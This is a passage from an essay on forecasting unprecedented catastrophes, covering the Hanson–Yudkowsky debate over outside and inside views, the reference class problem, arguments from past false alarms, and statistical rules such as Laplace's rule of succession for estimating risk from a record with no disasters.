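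Yudkowsky can reply that uncertainty doesn't always affect both views equally. The engineers who built the first Moon rocket had no earlier landings to count, but they understood the parts. Hanson's point holds where people understand neither the parts nor the whole, and Phaecrinon had partly conceded it when he said that perhaps nothing could be done. Hanson's claim of "roughly comparable value" is harder to accept, because he gave no data for it, and even if it is true on average, it is little help with any particular problem.

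Hanson also complained that he had not yet seen an inside analysis of AI with clear results that others could review. On whether one group might pull far ahead, he had seen only the argument that nobody knew enough to rule it out. He called that a pretty weak argument. It is weak for catastrophes too, because an event that nobody can rule out could have a probability of one in three or one in a billion.

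### The hammer and the hemlock

The two men debated at length that November, and their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, Yudkowsky calls the cautious reasoning of the third domain the "weak inside view", which yields loose conclusions about direction but no precise numbers.

His example was Moore's Law, the trend of ever cheaper computing power. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines that think far faster than people, because the trend depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If engineers thought a million times faster, he argued, progress ought to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. More generally, a pattern may not hold after a change in whatever produces it.

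Hanson disliked this talk of deep causes and surface patterns. He said that all reasoning ignores some details and keeps others, and that the right details to keep depend on the purpose. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, while someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall needs its texture and colour. Comparing the hammer with a mask because they have similar colours is superficial for judging how heavy the hammer is to carry, but appropriate for decorating.

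Yudkowsky asked how people know which details to keep. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that shape matters too, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but would be very annoying to pack. People notice this when they imagine packing the pin, so they are already thinking about causes when they choose what to compare. He also contrasted two reasons to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. It has killed other people, and it contains a chemical that disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles. The chemical's effect would support the prediction even if nobody had ever seen a person drink hemlock.

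Hanson replied that some concepts have a better record than others. His came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades. Yudkowsky had developed many of his himself, and few other people had used them. This is a fair reason to trust Hanson's concepts more at first, but it doesn't settle whether they apply to AI, because the economists tested them on economies run by human beings. Hanson put the chance that his historical growth pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

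### Using the outside view to end an argument

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) shifted his criticism from the outside view itself to how people use the phrase. He describes an imaginary student who plans to finish an assignment eight days early. The student planned to finish the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. A forecaster can predict that the student will finish this one about one day early, and can offer a bet when the student starts to explain why this time will be different.

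The student's record supports the forecaster's estimate, and experiments in which detailed planning made people more optimistic support her decision to ignore the student's explanation. Yudkowsky complained that people also ignore explanations in subjects where nobody has done such experiments. For example, someone compares AI with a few past events, calls the result the outside view, and treats any further argument about AI as an excuse. Research on homework is not evidence that arguments about how an AI would improve itself make forecasts worse.

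By this time he had relaxed the coin-flip standard. He asked only that the past cases come from "the same big barrel", not that they be strictly independent and identical. In practice, this means the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. This test is much better than the one from 2005, and a forecaster can apply it without first deciding whether a class is obvious. The result still depends on which differences she counts, as Hanson's hammer example shows.

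Hanson thought it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation, since he had gone on discussing Yudkowsky's arguments long after making his growth forecast. He agreed that the two views are ends of a continuum. Outside views mostly use features that many people already know to be useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. He cared mainly about how well grounded the features were. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt discussion, but maintained that Hanson had done so in the growth post by telling readers to expect excuses for treating the next case as an exception.

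Another commenter distinguished predicting that a certain kind of evidence will be poor from refusing to hear it, which neither man had done clearly. That distinction seems right, and it defends Hanson better than his own argument did. By the end the two were close to agreeing on procedure. A forecaster can list the past events without labels and see how much they imply, as Yudkowsky wanted, and also talk frankly about their concepts and the record of others who have used them, as Hanson wanted.

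The remaining disagreement was about throwing evidence away. One reader of the 2008 dialogue had already explained the problem with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I)

Here H is the hypothesis, I is the background information, including past cases, and D is what the forecaster learns about the present case. A forecaster who stops at the base rate uses only the first term on the right. For example, if 40 percent of curriculum teams fail, the odds of failure are 40 to 60. If a team has some trait that is twice as common among failures as among successes, the odds become 80 to 60 and the chance of failure rises to 57 percent, so it would be a mistake to ignore the trait.

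Nobody in the debate disputed the theorem. Hanson's position is that people are bad at judging its second term. For example, the students who planned their Christmas shopping in detail wrongly treated the plan as evidence that they would finish early. In 2010, a commenter replied that anyone who wants to discard evidence should first show that the bias affects the question at hand. Hanson answered that neither view uses all the evidence, so neither deserves special treatment.

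Experiments on the planning fallacy found that people were too optimistic about their own projects. If that bias extends to safety, the builders of a dangerous machine will underestimate its risk, and correcting for the bias would raise the estimate. Someone who cites the planning fallacy to dismiss a warning is therefore correcting in the wrong direction, unless they have separate evidence that people who give warnings exaggerate.

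Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had concentrated too much on homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, a more serious subject than homework and one the experts had real knowledge of. Someone familiar with Robyn Dawes's related work on medical experts replied that some of Dawes's models used the experts' own judgments about parts of the problem as inputs. Those results favour combining judgments by formula, which is different from ignoring the details of the case.

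### When people stop building models

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, with examples from business. One founder, whose company made a physical product that Yudkowsky called "snowshoes" to disguise it, expected the company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. When Yudkowsky asked how many people would benefit from switching to the new product, the founder thought the question invited fantasy. Another founder wanted to put an early version in front of users and see what happened, without first predicting whether they would want it.

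He worried that people who learn to distrust their theories stop forming any, and then learn less from experience, because a result can only count against a prediction that someone has made. He admitted that his retelling was unfair to the people involved. Three anecdotes from one side of a conversation also can't show how common the problem is. He granted that a person who can't abandon a failed theory might be better off without one.

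The argument does identify a limit of base rates. The founder can't learn what to do next from an average for similar companies. Similarly, a government might use a base rate for laboratory accidents to decide how much to worry, but it couldn't use that rate to decide what to guard against. Freitas's account of runaway replicators led him to recommend watching for them early. So even someone who estimates a risk entirely from past cases needs an account of the mechanism to reduce that risk.

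### Borrowed authority

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, once recommended that people use the outside view far more than comes naturally. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew that advice and proposed that people stop using the term. His list of things he had heard people call an outside view included comparison with a reference class, but also extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and one well-known model of when powerful AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

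He guessed from conversations that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The figure is unreliable, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The experiments gave one method a good reputation, and people were extending that reputation to methods the experiments never tested. For instance, someone who knows that projects run late might double a forecast and call this the outside view. But if they chose the factor of two by intuition, they have made a second guess instead of using the record of past projects to correct their bias.

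Kokotajlo opens with a remark he had heard, that people can only understand an AGI takeoff through the outside view because no one has ever seen one. (AGI is AI with human-level ability across the board, and a takeoff is its rapid advance beyond that.) He thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases. A reader defended the remark by arguing that where examples are scarce, good models may be scarcer still. This is a fair reply, and it repeats Hanson's point about uncertainty, but it makes the outside view a last resort with no special authority.

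Kokotajlo didn't object to reference classes or anything else on his lists, but he wanted people to name the method they were using. Yudkowsky agreed about the problem but doubted that this would fix it, predicting that people would start calling their favourite analogies "reference class forecasting". Another commenter questioned the line Yudkowsky drew between an analogy and a true reference class, since even the assumption that this year's Christmas shopping will go like last year's is a judgment. That judgment is much safer than any comparison for AI, but the difference is one of degree, as Hanson had said.

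One later reviewer of the post objected to the ban, saying that the distinction had often helped them reach better answers and that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" without anyone proposing to drop them. The reviewer added that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan and tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer suggested asking people what they mean, and Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his original proposal. A second reviewer thought the methods on each list did have something in common, because the outside methods rely on patterns and the inside methods on mechanisms. Others suggested saying "an outside view", since "the outside view" implies there is only one.

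The milder advice has mostly prevailed. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, still uses both terms but notes that they have several senses and that some people would rather avoid them. Bloggers were still linking to Kokotajlo's post in June 2026. Whether or not anyone gives up the terms, he is right that a forecaster can claim the support of the experiments only if she has done what they tested.

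### No record of who was right

In principle, someone could settle much of this dispute by collecting past cases in which the two views led to different predictions at the time, and counting how often each view's prediction was closer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such a record would be interesting, but that he couldn't think of a single historical case in which a weak inside view had conflicted with the extension of a trend. In 2010 one reader asked for any evidence that the weak inside view did better than chance, and another agreed that a proper data set would help. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky produced such a data set in these exchanges.

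A 2013 post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, gives an example from computer chips. The speed at which chips carried out instructions one after another had risen for decades, through several changes in how engineers built them. The outside-view forecast was that it would keep rising through the next change, while the inside-view forecast was that power use and heat would limit it around 2005. The trend broke in 2004. Reasoning about mechanisms succeeded here, but this is a single example, chosen after the result was known, and engineers understand heat in chips far better than anyone understands how a new technology might cause a global catastrophe.

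The record is too small to show whether a crude outside view usually works better on unprecedented questions, as Hanson holds, or a cautious inside view does, as Yudkowsky holds. Yudkowsky's demand for nearly identical cases, which he loosened in 2010 but didn't drop, is too strict, because looser comparisons can still give a forecaster a useful minimum. Plato's rule that the outside view is always better is also wrong, though Hanson never held it in that form. Hanson is right that ignorance damages both views. Yudkowsky is also right that nobody can choose a reference class without some idea of what causes the outcome, and two people with different ideas about that can look at the same history and count different cases.

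## Which past cases count as similar

Two forecasters who count different past cases will report different base rates, and the rules of probability don't determine which rate to believe. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn, whose book *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, illustrated it with made-up statistics. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his doctor would reach opposite conclusions about sending him there depending on which statistic the doctor used.

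The doctor knows two things:

P(helped | English) ≤ 0.1

P(helped | consumptive) = 0.9

The doctor needs a third probability, P(helped | English and consumptive). If English consumptives are only a small part of each group, any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the other two probabilities. Madeira might help all of them or none, and the doctor can't calculate which. He would have to find out what happened to English consumptives who went there.

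The twentieth-century German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But every added detail leaves fewer cases to count. David Manheim (2020), an experienced competitive forecaster, shows how quickly they run out by asking in *Multitudinous outside views* how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Kim was then 37, and male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. In his family, his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was killed by rebels. Kim is the only member of the last class, so it has no statistics.

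Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem also affects theories that don't define probability as a frequency in a class, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought that only frequency theories faced it. Someone who may believe whatever she likes doesn't have to choose a class, but then nobody has a reason to act on her number. If she bases her belief on the records, she has to decide which ones to use. Hájek proposed that every probability is relative to some condition. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and there is no single true chance apart from such conditions. This explains what the numbers mean, but Hájek conceded that the doctor still has to choose which one to act on.

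The problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer with thousands of patients can try different ways of sorting them and keep the one that predicts best overall. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem in this way but cannot solve it for any one individual. Someone judging whether a particular new technology could cause a global catastrophe, like Smith's doctor, has only one case and cannot try again.

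### Reference class tennis

The same thing happened when people tried to find a reference class for self-improving AI, meaning AI that can redesign itself to become more capable. LessWrong forum user taw proposed "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". By taw's count, none of those beliefs had come true, so taw argued that nobody should expect AI to transform the world either.

Readers objected that new worlds had arrived, for example with farming and the Industrial Revolution. This doesn't quite answer taw, who was counting beliefs. Nobody predicted that farming would change the world, so it belongs in a class of transformations but not in a class of predictions. But taw never published a list of the beliefs behind the success rate of zero, and some early industrialists did expect machinery to change society. Another reader put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the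 future will be just like the past" and gave that class a success rate of zero too.

taw used the same method on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Cryonics promises a very long life, and everything else that ever promised one has failed. But it also belongs with heart transplants and resuscitation, which bring people back from conditions that doctors once considered final. Neither description is false, and a small change in the wording takes the success rate from zero to something respectable.

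Hanson had meanwhile chosen a class with a much more exciting record. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he describes history as a series of abrupt transitions, each of which sharply raised the rate of growth. These are his figures:

| What grew | When it began | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Size of animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
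| Number of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Number of farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

From this Hanson extrapolated that the next transition, which AI might set off, would produce an economy that doubles every one to two weeks.

The table contains only three transitions. They shortened the doubling time by factors of about 148, 267 and 57, using today's doubling time of 15 years for industry. If the next transition shortened it by one of the same factors, the economy would double every three to fourteen weeks. Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks is shorter, so he must have used more than these ratios. The table also measures growth first in brain size, then in the number of people, and then in economic output. To treat these as stages of one process, a forecaster needs a theory of what drives growth,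 and that theory is an inside view.

The last part of this history looks different if it isn't divided into eras. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took between the year 0 and 1975: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This series looks more like steady acceleration than a sudden jump. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. A forecaster could use these numbers to predict further acceleration, or use only the most recent ones to predict that growth will stay near its current rate.

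Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Each side answers the other's reference class with its own, and no rule settles which class is better. If he had to choose one, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human beings began to design things that evolution could not. Judging by that class, people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". He didn't offer this as a serious forecast, and he complained that each side could claim afterwards to have been right. If AI took off suddenly, people would say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say that it resembled the arrival of farming, and if nothing happened, that it resembled the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

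Two people who agree on the reference class can still draw opposite lessons from it, because one may look at the average of the past cases and the other at their trend. In the comments, Hanson suggested that the obvious reference class for meeting aliens was earlier contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead plot how much more peaceful contact had become as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

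A bigger difficulty is that none of these three classes gives a base rate for a global catastrophe, because none is a set of dangerous things with a count of how many led to disaster. taw's class gives the share of prophecies that came true. Hanson's gives growth rates, but an economy that doubles every two weeks might be wonderful for the people in it or might kill them. Yudkowsky's suggests only that the change could be large.

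### The argument from false alarms

A more direct argument is that people have often predicted terrible harm from something new and often nothing happened, so perhaps we should expect the latest warning to be wrong too. In 2005, Hanson proposed counting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, which would test a version of this argument.

Predictions that are still open would be hard to count. Someone counting in 1900 would have scored an 1800 prediction of powered flight as a failure. Successes are also easy to miss, because people find precedents for things once they have happened. After the Wright brothers flew, their machine looked like a development of gliders and bicycles, and a historian might no longer consider it unprecedented.

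Most people who use the argument just give an example and don't count cases. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to understand why anyone finds this persuasive in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). The title refers to an online thread which argued that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander replies that people have also feared things that did happen, and that they worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until these had harmed a great many people.

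Alexander considers whether the coffee story is meant as a reminder of a general tendency to panic over nothing. That argument would require showing that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers, which he thinks nobody has done and may be impossible. He also admits that his own side uses the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one, but this shows only that one confident denial was wrong.

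The coffee example may not be a false alarm. According to the thread, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would foster revolution. Alexander notes that people did organise in coffee houses, and that this contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. Whether the warning failed depends on whether we treat it as a warning about the drink or about the meetings in coffee houses.

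An example is also weak evidence if someone went looking for it. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether 90 percent of alarms are false or only 50 percent. If she picks one alarm at random and it is false, she should consider the higher figure somewhat more likely than before, because this result is 1.8 times as likely (0.9 / 0.5) if that figure is right. But suppose someone who wants to dismiss a warning looks through 20 past alarms and tells her about a false one. His chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.1²⁰ if 90 percent are false and 1 − 0.5²⁰ if half are. Both are so close to 1 that she learns almost nothing from his example. Alexander makes the same point without the arithmetic.

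### What a fair count would show

A warning wouldn't be a reason to relax even if a fair count found that nine out of ten warnings were false. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, ten of them dangerous. People warn about nine of the dangerous ones and 90 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 9 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Nobody warned | 1 | 900 | 0.1% |
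| All technologies | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |

In this invented example, about 91 percent of warnings are false alarms, but a technology that someone has warned about is still nine times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. The record of false alarms is a good reason not to take a warning at face value. A reader who had put the danger at 50 percent because an expert sounded worried should lower her estimate to 9 percent. But the record gives her no reason to go below 1 percent, the rate for an average technology. That would make sense only if people warned about a larger share of harmless technologies than of dangerous ones. She can't learn whether they do from a list of false alarms, because it includes only the 90 harmless technologies that drew warnings.

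The table also shows why a class of predictions differs from a class of technologies. Hanson in 2005, taw and the coffee thread all used predictions, which appear in the first row. Someone who asks how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous needs the last row, which includes harm that nobody foresaw. The two classes have base rates of 9 percent and 1 percent here, and with other numbers the gap could be much larger. Neither the safety of technology nor the reliability of the people who warn about it can be inferred from the other.

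Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In the 1970s chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst forecasts never came true. The warning looks like a false alarm if we consider only how much harm occurred. To see that it was correct, we have to ask what would have happened without the agreement, which requires knowing how CFCs break down ozone. People whose predictions failed can misuse this argument by claiming that their warnings saved everyone. The argument is a good one for CFCs because scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer, and anyone who applies it to another warning needs comparable evidence.

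The best case for the argument from false alarms is that most people can't check a warning for themselves. A reader who knows no physics or computer science has little to go on except that certain people are alarmed, so she should want to know how often such people have been right. Hanson's proposal makes sense for her, because if people who said that nothing like this had ever happened before were nearly always wrong, she should give little weight to someone who says it now. The managers in Flyvbjerg's research who thought their projects were unique are a mild reason to suspect that such claims have a poor record.

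A fair version would have to include the warnings that came true and compare similar cases. One commenter on taw's post suggested that the class should match some details of the argument behind the new prediction. He rejected taw's class of beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, because those beliefs had no detailed argument worth discussing, but he accepted a class of predictions based on technology that is still far off. This seems right, because the failure of a religious prophecy is weak evidence against the warning of a chemist who can explain which reaction worries her.

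The discount also matters less as the reader learns more. A reader who can follow Freitas's calculation of how fast self-replicating machines might spread has less need to know how often people like Freitas are right. Even a heavily discounted risk of global catastrophe may be worth acting on, as it is for the reader who has lowered their estimate to 9 percent.

### Twenty-six alarms

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, tried to count past alarms in order to predict the outcome of the alarm over global warming. They searched the literature and asked experts with different viewpoints to nominate cases. A case qualified if someone had forecast a human catastrophe from the effects of human activity on the physical environment, if scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast, and if people had called for strong action. They found 26 cases, scored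 each one, and planned to derive their forecast from the scores using a rule chosen beforehand.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought this procedure looked good but that Green and Armstrong had carried it out badly. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. Green and Armstrong scored its accuracy as −1, meaning the effect went in the opposite direction from the forecast. Gelman's impression was that experts think wiring has no effect on cancer, which should be scored 0.

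The other case was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and that Gelman had spent years studying. Green and Armstrong scored this as −1 too, which would mean that radon in the home saved lives. Gelman called that a minority view and said that, as far as he knew, radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They also classed the government's response as harmful, but Gelman thought most observers would say that advising people to test their homes had saved lives at a reasonable cost. A commenter who went through the same categories scored the radon warning as accurate and the policy's effect as uncertain.

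Another commenter noticed that all 26 alarms had an accuracy score of 0 or −1. If no warning in a class came true, any rule for combining the scores will lead to the forecast that the next one won't either. Green and Armstrong wrote down their criteria in advance, which limited their freedom to choose convenient cases, but they still had to judge what had happened in each case, and at least one of those judgments, the score for radon, looks plainly wrong.

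Gelman also doubted that these cases were similar enough to climate change. Radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while climate change might flood whole countries. He thought the smaller cases could still be useful, because statisticians can learn about rare disasters from lesser events that come before them, as long as they model the extrapolation explicitly. A list that treats radon and climate change as examples of the same thing omits that step.

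### Ways to choose better

The method behind that project, structured analogies, did better in its original tests. When people forecast by analogy, they often reason from one past case that comes readily to mind. With structured analogies, an expert lists several past cases, rates how similar each is to the new one, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. Someone else then works out the forecast from those ratings, so the expert can't adjust the result to fit a hunch.

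Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts predict the decisions that people made in eight conflicts. Experts who didn't use structured analogies were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, or 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together didn't improve accuracy.

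The gain from 32 to 46 percent is useful, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent comes from a subgroup that may have known more to begin with, so we can't attribute all of it to the method. People in that subgroup had also lived through something similar, whereas nobody has direct experience of a technology destroying civilisation.

Experts also can't tell from their own confidence whether they need help. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises a companion study of experts who forecast without any method. Their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, and their 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41 percent of the time. With so few forecasts the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that an expert who feels sure of an analogy has found a good one.

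Another remedy is to ask what the cases in a class have in common that would produce the outcome. When reference classes work, it is often because things that look alike share the causes that matter. Curriculum teams, for example, run late because they all depend on busy people and slow officials. A forecaster can also ask why each past false alarm was false. The alarm about power lines was false because the lines apparently don't cause cancer. That is strong evidence against an alarm about the weak magnetic field of a new kitchen appliance, but no evidence about an engineered virus, which would do harm in a completely different way.

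This test is better for ruling out bad reference classes than for finding good ones. It rules out coffee, since nothing that made coffee safe would also make AI safe. But it doesn't settle whether to compare AI to Hanson's growth transitions or Yudkowsky's origin of life, because the two men disagree about what would drive the change.

A forecaster can guard against her own bias by choosing the class before she knows what result it will give. Ideally, the person who compiles the list wouldn't know which forecast it is for, and the people who score each warning would go by what its authors wrote at the time. A class chosen this way can still be wrong. Manheim gives the example of someone forecasting COVID-19 in mid-March 2020. The infectious diseases that had emerged over the previous decade were an obvious class to choose in advance, and in his view clearly the wrong one. With hindsight,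 he thinks the right class was diseases whose spread depends on control measures, but he admits he doesn't know how a forecaster could have picked it at the time.

Manheim advises using several reference classes, because each one reflects a particular model of the world. A demographer would group Kim Jong-un with North Korean men of his age, and a political scientist would group him with dictators. If both classes give similar answers, it hardly matters which is right. If they don't, the forecaster at least knows that her answer depends on the choice of class.

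Readers pointed out that this leaves open which classes to include and how much weight to give each, and one of them offered $100 for a solution. Another noted that the supply of classes is practically unlimited. N company shares can form 2ᴺ groups to compare with Tesla's, and the groups a forecaster thinks of depend on what she happens to have seen before. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but that a good causal model would help more. Tesla's shares had spent 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was useless as a guide when the price was $1,800. He would look at the price of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect the shares to move. He says that in a forecasting tournament this method easily outperformed models that colleagues built from past prices.

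No market offers a similar shortcut for a global catastrophe, because nobody could collect on the bet. Using several classes can still help if the forecaster first writes down what each one measures. For self-improving AI, averaging taw's zero with Hanson's doubling time of one to two weeks would make no sense, because one is a success rate and the other is a speed. She can use the class of past warnings to judge how far to trust the people who are worried. To estimate the danger itself, she needs a class of technologies, perhaps only those that could spread beyond anyone's control. No technology in any such class has wiped out humanity, so the base rate will be zero.

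## What a record without catastrophes can show

The next technology can carry risk even if the base rate of catastrophe is zero. Someone who has flipped a coin three times and seen only tails also has a base rate of zero for heads. Statisticians have several ways to estimate the risk of an outcome that has never occurred, and all of them give an answer above zero that shrinks as the record gets longer.

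### Three formulas for zero cases

Suppose n cases have passed without a catastrophe. Each had the same unknown chance p of causing one, and no case affected another. The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. The forecaster begins by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after n safe cases her estimate for the next one is

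P(catastrophe) = 1 / (n + 2)

We can derive the formula by picking p at random between 0 and 1, picking another such number for each case, and counting the case as a catastrophe if its number is below p. After n safe cases, p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers picked so far. The next case is a catastrophe only if its number is lower still, making it the lowest of n + 2. The newest number is as likely as any other to be the lowest, whatever the order of the earlier ones, so the chance is 1/(n + 2).

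Laplace's starting point is less neutral than it looks. A forecaster who treated every value of p² as equally likely would get a different answer, although she would know no more about the risk. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a starting point that gives the same result whichever scale she uses. Here it puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, and the estimate becomes

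P(catastrophe) = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Both formulas amount to adding imaginary cases to the record. Laplace's adds one catastrophe and one safe case, and Jeffreys's adds half of each.

A third method gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. The chance of n safe cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The forecaster looks for the value of p that would make this only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n when n is large

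The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. If the risk were above this bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is below the bound, because someone who already had good reason to think the risk was high could reasonably still believe it is above the bound after seeing the clean record.

Here are the results for two invented records, one of 20 technologies that people feared and one of a million textbooks.

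| | 20 feared technologies | A million textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 4.5% | 1 in a million |
| Jeffreys's prior | 2.4% | 0.5 in a million |
| 95 percent upper bound | 14% | 3 in a million |

The shortcut 3/n gives 15 percent for the technologies, slightly more than the exact figure of 14 percent. None of these figures is reassuring for a technology that could kill everyone, since few people would board an aircraft with a 2.4 percent chance of crashing. Twenty safe cases are too few to show that a risk is small.

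### Why we trust textbooks more than the count allows

A one-in-a-million chance that the next textbook will destroy the world is far higher than anyone believes. Under the rule of succession, after n safe cases, the chance that the next m will all be safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million harmless textbooks, this gives a chance of about 50 percent that at least one of the next million will destroy the world. Jeffreys's prior gives about 29 percent. Education ministries rightly don't worry about this.

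The rest of our confidence comes from knowing how textbooks work, and that an ordinary one has no way to do worldwide harm. This knowledge justifies a much lower probability of catastrophe than a count of a million past textbooks could alone.

Knowing how a project works can also raise the estimate of its risk. If a manuscript contained working instructions for making a lethal virus, a publisher should ignore the million harmless books before it.

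### When the cases are not alike

The formulas assume that every case carries the same risk and that the risk stays constant. These assumptions roughly hold for textbooks but not for technologies, where the number of relevant cases may be much smaller than it seems. Suppose that 19 of the 20 feared technologies could harm only people nearby and one could spread by copying itself. A forecaster judging another self-copying technology might decide that only that one is similar enough to count. With n = 1, the rule of succession gives 33 percent, Jeffreys's prior gives 25 percent, and the upper bound is 95 percent. She has learned almost nothing, and she can't use the formulas to decide whether n should be 1 or 20.

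Many of the cases are also unfinished. The curriculum teams Fox recalled had already finished or given up, but nuclear weapons still exist and could cause a catastrophe later, so counting them as a safe case is premature. A zero-event record also leaves out near misses, because a technology that almost caused a disaster adds one case to n, just like a technology that never came close.

The risk may also be rising. The article *Extinction of the human species* says that people developed nuclear bombs and the means to coordinate their use on a wide scale only in the last century, and that even more devastating weapons are likely. If so, most of the record comes from a time when nobody had the power to cause such harm.

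In a 2019 paper, Bostrom illustrated the possibility that the worst invention is still to come by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is roughly that the urn contains at least one.

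Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe retold Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn in their Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. They count nuclear weapons as a grey ball, a harmful invention that doesn't destroy civilization, and say we were lucky that they are hard to make. In a world where people could make them from glass, metal and an electric current, the destruction would stop only when the ruins could no longer supply the materials. Physicists couldn't have known which of these worlds they lived in until they did the physics.

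A run of good draws reveals little about the rest of the urn. If the urn holds 1,000 balls and one is black, there is a 98 percent chance that 20 draws will miss it. Someone who initially thought the urn was equally likely to hold one black ball or none should still put the chance of a black ball at 49.5 percent after 20 good draws. If there is a black ball, people who keep drawing until the urn is empty are certain to find it.

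Real inventions aren't random draws, though. People tend to make the easier ones first, so past inventions may differ from future ones. One invention can also change how dangerous another is. For example, a faster way of making vaccines would make an engineered virus less deadly. The clean record could therefore lead us to underestimate or overestimate the risk, and we can't tell which from Bostrom's image.

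### Choosing where to start

When there is no record (n = 0), both estimates give a probability of 50 percent. Before anyone had written a textbook, a forecaster using either formula would have given the first one a 50 percent chance of destroying the world. The starting point also depends on how she divides up the record. If she counts years since the first nuclear weapon, she starts with a 50 percent chance of extinction in the first year, but if she counts days, she starts with the same chance on the first day.

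Tom Davidson tried to remove this oddity in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know when researchers would build AGI, which also had a zero-event record, since people had been trying since 1956 and nobody had succeeded. Instead of starting at 50 percent, he chose the probability of success in the first year by looking at other things, such as how often researchers achieve ambitious goals that a whole field takes seriously. If f is that first probability, a simple version of his rule is

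P(next case) = 1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f to one half gives the rule of succession again. Davidson favoured an f of about 1 in 300 for AGI, so 64 years without AGI would lower the estimate for the next year only to 1 in 364.

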